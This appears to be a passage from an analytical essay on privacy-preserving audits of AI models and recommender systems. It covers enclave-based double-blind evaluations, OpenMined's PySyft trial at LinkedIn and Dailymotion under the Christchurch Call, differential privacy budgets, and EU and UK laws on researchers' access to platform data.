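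Beers and Toner argue that the technology has removed privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing an audit, so legislators can concentrate on giving researchers rights. They want the law to protect auditors and require owners to comply with important research that they would rather decline. Their example is the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to give information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. A law for frontier models would need a similar body to decide which audits are important enough. It would also have to cover the code as well as the project, or an owner could agree to the audit and then reject each program.

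Another approach is to share the decision about how a model may be used. In 2024 OpenMined responded to an NTIA consultation on models with public weights (parameters), in a submission that Beers and Toner credit to Strahm. She argued that publishing the weights lets anyone misuse a model, while keeping them private leaves one company to decide what counts as misuse. According to the extract in OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate*, she proposed placing the model in an enclave that several parties control. For example, the company, a national regulator and an ethics committee might each have a vote, and any use would be allowed if two of the three agreed.

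In an audit, this rule would remove the company's veto, because the regulator and the committee could approve a test over its objection. Requiring all three to agree would restore the veto. Strahm also described much larger voting groups, up to a whole country in which any two people could approve a use. That would make a model nearly as available as if its weights were public, with nearly the same risk of misuse.

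Shared control still requires getting the model into the enclave. Strahm wrote that a company might do this "voluntarily or by some other means", but a company that wants to keep its veto is unlikely to volunteer. The company would also keep its original copy, and the other two parties would have no vote over how that copy is used. Whoever launches and pays for an enclave can switch it off, as Trask, Messing and colleagues note, so the company should not host it. Shared control could make a legal right to audit easier to enforce, but it is a poor substitute for that right.

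The same submission proposed separating a model's dangerous knowledge from the rest. DeepMind had built a model, RETRO, that looked up text in a database instead of memorising all of it, and performed comparably to OpenAI's GPT-3 at a twenty-fifth of the size. A company worried about biological weapons could leave biology out of the database and publish everything else. This would withhold only the biology that the model had not also learned in training.

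### Enclaves and PySyft in 2026

In the submission, Strahm forecast that with proper investment, both ideas could be ready for production scale in two to three years, meaning 2026 or 2027. Enclaves have moved closer to that goal but have not reached it.

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. Outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an H100 enclave without seeing the model's weights, and Google did not see their questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to draw out content harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*,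 PySyft handled the submission, approval and running of each side's code.

This is an advance on the 2024 pilot because both sides had something to lose. Trask, Messing and colleagues also describe how the owner can hide the model's architecture by redacting parts of the code. The enclave guarantees that the redacted parts use only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out. Both sides still have to approve the code. The account comes from the participants, and its lead author is affiliated with both Google and OpenMined. Flash Lite is also a small model built for speed and low cost, and by August 2026 it was far from Google's most capable.

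Performance is no longer much of an obstacle. Strahm's submission described GPU enclaves as comparable in speed to ordinary chips, and later measurements mostly support her. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly steady loss of throughput, and the larger of the two models tested could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests than it could handle without protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that changes to software and settings removed most of the loss on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

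Protecting the largest models is harder because they run on many GPUs at once. The H100 does not encrypt its main memory or its direct links to other GPUs, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), though Blackwell chips do both. VentureBeat reported that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced at the start of 2026, extends the protection to 72 GPUs in one rack. But in June the programme of the CC Summit (2026), a conference on this technology, still listed attesting dozens of chips as a single trusted system among the challenges an Nvidia talk would cover. A double-blind evaluation of a leading model would probably require such attestation.

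OpenMined's software is also still changing quickly. Its newer package, described in PyPI's *Syft-client*, sends requests through Google Drive, so an owner needs no new server. The private data stays on the owner's machine, and the owner still approves each job. PyPI's *recent updates for syft-client* (2026) lists thirteen versions released on one day in October 2025, and the version number had not passed 0.1 by the following spring. Given this and a hardware trial on one small model, enclave audits are at the stage of a serious pilot, with about a year left in Strahm's forecast.

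The chips also have weaknesses. In 2025 researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology showed that someone with physical access to a machine could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could use the keys to defeat Nvidia's GPU protection as well, and run AI work with no enclave. Intel (2025) replied that its technology is not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

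It therefore matters who owns the data centre. In the 2026 evaluation, the questions were supposed to stay secret from Google, but the enclave was in Google's own cloud. The secrecy depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not working together against the user, and here the provider was also the company being examined. Nothing suggests that Google tried to read the questions, and being caught would hurt it far more than a better test score would help. An auditor with more sensitive material could still insist on a third company's data centre. Anthropic and AISI used Microsoft's in 2024.

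## The Christchurch Call trial at LinkedIn and Dailymotion

OpenMined ran its first large trial of PySyft on two online platforms, using real users' data. The trial grew out of a terrorist attack on 15 March 2019, when a man killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. A New Zealand government report found that online content had helped to radicalise him. New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, responded with the Christchurch Call, a commitment by governments and technology companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Members also agreed to review whether their algorithms drive people towards such content.

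That review needed data the companies were reluctant to share. In September 2022 Ardern and Macron announced the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, in which New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft would support OpenMined in building tools for outside researchers. The work was expected to take about nine months and cost roughly US$1.5 million, according to the launch announcement, *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes* (posted by Hearn, 2022). Microsoft pledged $500,000, according to OpenMined. RNZ's *Christchurch Call pushes against the algorithms* (2022) reported that Meta and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, did not take part. The plan never included the messaging app Telegram.

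Twitter was a founding partner. Under the plan, its machine-learning ethics team would supply the proof of concept, and trusted partners would then repeat Twitter's own study of how its algorithm amplified content. Beers and Toner, in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, count Twitter among the first phase's collaborations. But the published audits do not cover Twitter, and OpenMined's own accounts name only LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion as platforms where it deployed the software.

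Strahm's documented role in the project is mostly in policy and publication, and no published source credits her with designing or running the audits. She published OpenMined's post on the Microsoft partnership, and her 2023 submission to NTIA cites the project. Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia wrote the October 2024 technical report on the audits. Strahm is the fourth of eleven authors on a later paper that restates the results, *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025).

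### Two platforms and four researchers

The first phase ended on 11 November 2023, almost fourteen months after the launch. Four outside researchers, three in the United States and one in Britain, tested their code on mock data and then sent it to the platforms through PySyft. One began with descriptive statistics that the others could build on.

LinkedIn supplied about 70 million rows. Each row recorded the top-ranked post in one user's feed during one session, according to OpenDP, an open-source project whose software protected the answers. Dailymotion supplied 10 million records of video recommendations, which included a "suggestiveness" score combining signs of violence and sexual content.

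The researchers did not work for either platform, but they may not have been independent of OpenMined. The technical report also has four authors, all of whom Wagh and colleagues list under OpenMined. If these were the same four people, OpenMined supplied both the software on trial and the auditors. That would matter little to the statistics but a good deal to any judgement of how easy the software was to use.

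Dailymotion's staff reviewed each query by hand, so the company kept the veto described earlier. LinkedIn required differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result. According to *OpenMined*, a listing in the UK government's collection of AI assurance techniques, differential privacy protected the queries at both companies. Wagh and colleagues say that Dailymotion chose manual approval instead, but they also describe one of the Dailymotion measures as differentially private. The researchers may have added that protection themselves.

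### Differential privacy and the privacy budget

Statistics from a dataset can reveal information about individuals even after their names are removed. If an auditor learns that 412 people at a company saw a post, and that 411 did when one particular employee is excluded, the auditor knows that this employee saw it. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each statistic.

A method *M* is ε-differentially private if the following holds for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data, and for any set of results *S*:

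Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

Including someone's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 0.5 that factor is about 1.65, so an auditor who sees the result learns little about whether the person was in the dataset.

The usual method for a count is to add noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve centred on zero. The average size of the noise is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person could change the count. In an example with invented numbers, an auditor asks how many sessions opened with a post about a political party, and the true answer is 1,000. If each user appears in only one row, Δ is 1. With ε = 0.5, the average size of the noise is then 2, so the auditor might receive 998 or 1,003.

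But a LinkedIn row stood for a session, and daily users have many sessions. If one user could account for 50 of the 1,000 rows, removing that user could lower the count by 50, and noise of about 2 would not hide the drop. Δ would then be 50 and the noise would average 100, a tenth of the true count. The data owner can reduce the noise by counting only a few rows per user, but this leaves out some of what heavy users saw. Protecting single sessions instead of whole users would also need less noise, but it would give a weaker privacy guarantee. OpenDP does not say which approach LinkedIn chose or what values of ε it set.

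The privacy budget prevents an auditor from cancelling out the noise by repeating a question and averaging the answers. In the simplest form of accounting, the ε values of successive queries add up, and the owner refuses further queries once the total reaches a limit. With a hypothetical limit of 2, the auditor could ask four questions at ε = 0.5. Twenty questions at ε = 0.1 would use the same budget, but the noise on the 50-session count would average 500.

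LinkedIn's data managers set the budgets, and PySyft enforced them. Individual budgets can limit auditors less than intended when they work together. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* describes a separate system, built for LinkedIn's own analytics, that gives each analyst a budget and assumes analysts do not collude. A team of four researchers normally shares its findings, so if each had a budget of 2, the team could learn as much as one person with a budget of 8.

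The budget also limits exploration. According to Wagh and colleagues, the researchers could not have run their LinkedIn queries successfully without mock data, but the mock data sometimes misled them. It was smaller and tidier than the real data, which had many extreme values. The researchers had to discover these differences through successive requests to the real server. Under ASPIRE, auditors should follow up surprising results, but each follow-up uses part of a fixed budget and leaves less for later questions.

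### What the researchers found

The best-known result is about how evenly each system spread its recommendations. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every item gets the same number of recommendations and approaches 1 if one item gets nearly all of them.

| Recommendation system | Gini coefficient | Share received by the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Dailymotion, algorithm A | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 75% |
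| Dailymotion, algorithm B | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 48% |
| LinkedIn, AI ranking | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 25% |
| LinkedIn, traditional ranking | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 23% |

OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports the 75% as a figure for Dailymotion as a whole, but Wagh and colleagues give it only for algorithm A, which handled 77% of the site's traffic. The large gap between the companies does not prove that LinkedIn's algorithm is fairer. LinkedIn's data covered only the first post in each session, and a professional network shows people posts from their own contacts, which spreads attention widely whatever the ranking method. Comparing LinkedIn's two rankings would be more informative because the platform is the same, but the difference between them is small and the margins of error overlap.

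Beers and Toner report that the researchers found Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately amplify the videos with the highest scores for suggestiveness. Algorithm A recommended videos across the whole range of scores without favouring the highest-scoring ones. Algorithms B and C recommended only videos scoring below 0.5, which Wagh and colleagues think was probably deliberate, to protect advertisers or comply with regulation.

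The LinkedIn audit also compared the industries represented in posts with US employment figures. Technology, finance and law were overrepresented by a factor of two to three, while service and government work were underrepresented. Wagh and colleagues present this as evidence that the method can uncover "subtle algorithmic biases". The evidence is weak, because lawyers and programmers may use LinkedIn more than cleaners do. To isolate the algorithm's effect, the researchers would have to compare the posts it ranked first with all the posts it could have chosen.

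### Recommendations and radicalisation

None of these results shows whether recommendations radicalise people, which was the question behind the initiative. The Dailymotion score measured violence and sex, and a recruitment video can contain neither. LinkedIn is also an unlikely place to find the process that worried the Call's members. Evan Henshaw-Plath, who helped create a forerunner of Twitter, described it to RNZ as an algorithm leading people from one video to the next until they reach white supremacist material. A log with one post per session would miss such a sequence.

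A fuller log would still record only what people saw and did on the platform. Someone who watches ten extremist videos may be a recruit, a journalist or an opponent of extremism. If the person was already an extremist, the recommendations may have reflected an existing interest. Researchers would also need a measure of beliefs or later behaviour, and a comparison with similar people who received different recommendations.

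Companies can make that comparison with a randomised experiment, like the one the film service would need. *Evaluating recommender systems*, a study commissioned by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, covers such experiments along with user surveys. CEIMIA's *Transparency mechanisms for social media recommender algorithms* concludes that the best methods for studying effects on users are the ones companies use internally. PySyft could let outsiders analyse an experiment's results, but the company would have to run the experiment first. The company could not ethically push extremist content at a random group, but it could recommend less of it to one group and see what changed.

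Another difficulty is that very few people become terrorists, and differential privacy works worst on small groups. Noise of 100 hardly affects a count of a million, but it would obscure a count of 30 people who moved from ordinary political videos to extremist ones. The initiative's founders said in their announcement that the project would not reveal everything about what algorithms do, but would help researchers get the data to find out.

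### The claim that privacy is no longer a barrier

The UK listing goes further, concluding from the trial that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers to external oversight of AI systems". The listing is on a government website but reads as OpenMined's own account, and it invites readers to contact the organisation on Slack.

The trial supports the claim well for one kind of study. LinkedIn and Dailymotion let outsiders compute statistics on millions of real records without giving them the records. Beers and Toner say this avoided the need for extensive legal review. A platform that refuses a similar request on privacy grounds should now have to explain why the same arrangement would not work.

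The claim is too broad when it covers AI systems in general, because the researchers studied logs and did not examine the inside of a model or try to make one misbehave. According to the same listing, PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the barriers had gone. The listing also gives no costs for the trial or for an ordinary audit to support its claim that the project showed PETs can lower the cost of access.

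Some researchers also need the individual-level data that the software is designed to withhold. Ofcom's *Researchers' access to information from regulated services* (2025) reports their argument that such data is essential for understanding online harm. OpenMined responded to this kind of demand in its *Feedback on the draft Delegated Regulation on data access* with the argument Strahm had made to NTIA, that researchers need answers and not data. That is true of many statistical studies, for which remote code can compute totals from individual records. But someone studying how recruiters disguise their appeals has to read the messages. Privacy is still a legitimate concern in that work, and vetting the researcher may protect people better than adding noise.

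### Later phases and legal rights to data

The initiative's later phases are so far mostly plans. The technical report proposed studying more platforms, how content spreads between them, and further sources of data on real-world effects. In 2025 the Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* still described a global research network as something participants would like to build.

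Wagh and colleagues have tested part of the technology for such an audit. They set up 1,000 nodes representing people with private sleep scores. Each node split its score into three pieces and sent them to different computers, which calculated the average without any computer having access to an individual score. This took about 59 seconds. Calculating an average is much simpler than the record matching that Strahm's film-service audit would need.

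A larger network would also need more platforms to agree. Ofcom's report, published in July 2025, found that researchers were losing access as companies withdrew data tools and the legal risks of collecting data from websites grew. It offered the government three options:

- **Clarify the existing law.** Researchers would know what they may collect, but would gain little access to non-public data.
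- **Place duties on platforms.** Companies would have to provide access, with a regulator to enforce the duty. Researchers might have no say in which data they received.
- **Create an independent intermediary.** It could vet researchers, handle their requests and mediate when a company refused. This would be expensive, and it was unclear whether any existing body had the skills.

The trial at LinkedIn and Dailymotion could technically fit within the second or third option, because both would allow the data to stay with the company. An intermediary that handled requests for specific data would do more to limit the veto, because the company would have to justify a refusal to someone other than the researcher. Ofcom thought a combination of the options would work best. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the UK government create such a scheme but does not require it to. Smart Data Research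 UK's *Social Platforms Data Access* (June 2026) notes that Ofcom's existing powers to demand information were not designed for independent research.

The European Union has gone further by providing for researchers' access to platform data in law. Before its Digital Services Act, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, independent researchers either worked in a legal grey zone or depended on close collaboration with platforms, as the Christchurch Call trial did. Article 40 of the Act gives them one route to data already visible to the public and another to non-public data. Under the second, regulators can require very large platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to mental health. The European Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025, and vetted researchers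 could apply from 29 October, according to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026).

Article 40 is the subject of a post by Strahm and several unsigned comments by OpenMined. In its feedback on the draft rules, OpenMined objected to a central store of copied platform data, which it thought would be insecure and very expensive. It wanted a thin layer of software that would send researchers' questions to each company's own systems. The final rules allow for controlled environments where researchers can work. OpenMined's *DSA Article 40 after EDMO* urges regulators to make remote code the default wherever researchers need more than public data, which would favour OpenMined's own software.

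With a legal right to data, researchers don't have to rely on a platform's goodwill, but a reluctant platform can still be slow. OpenMined, drawing on a guide by the European Digital Media Observatory, says that companies rarely refuse researchers outright but deliver data late, with too many restrictions or in an unusable form. It calls this "non-compliance by friction" and wants regulators to treat such delays as breaches of the law. Remote analysis would need the same enforcement, because companies can also be slow to approve the programs researchers want to run.
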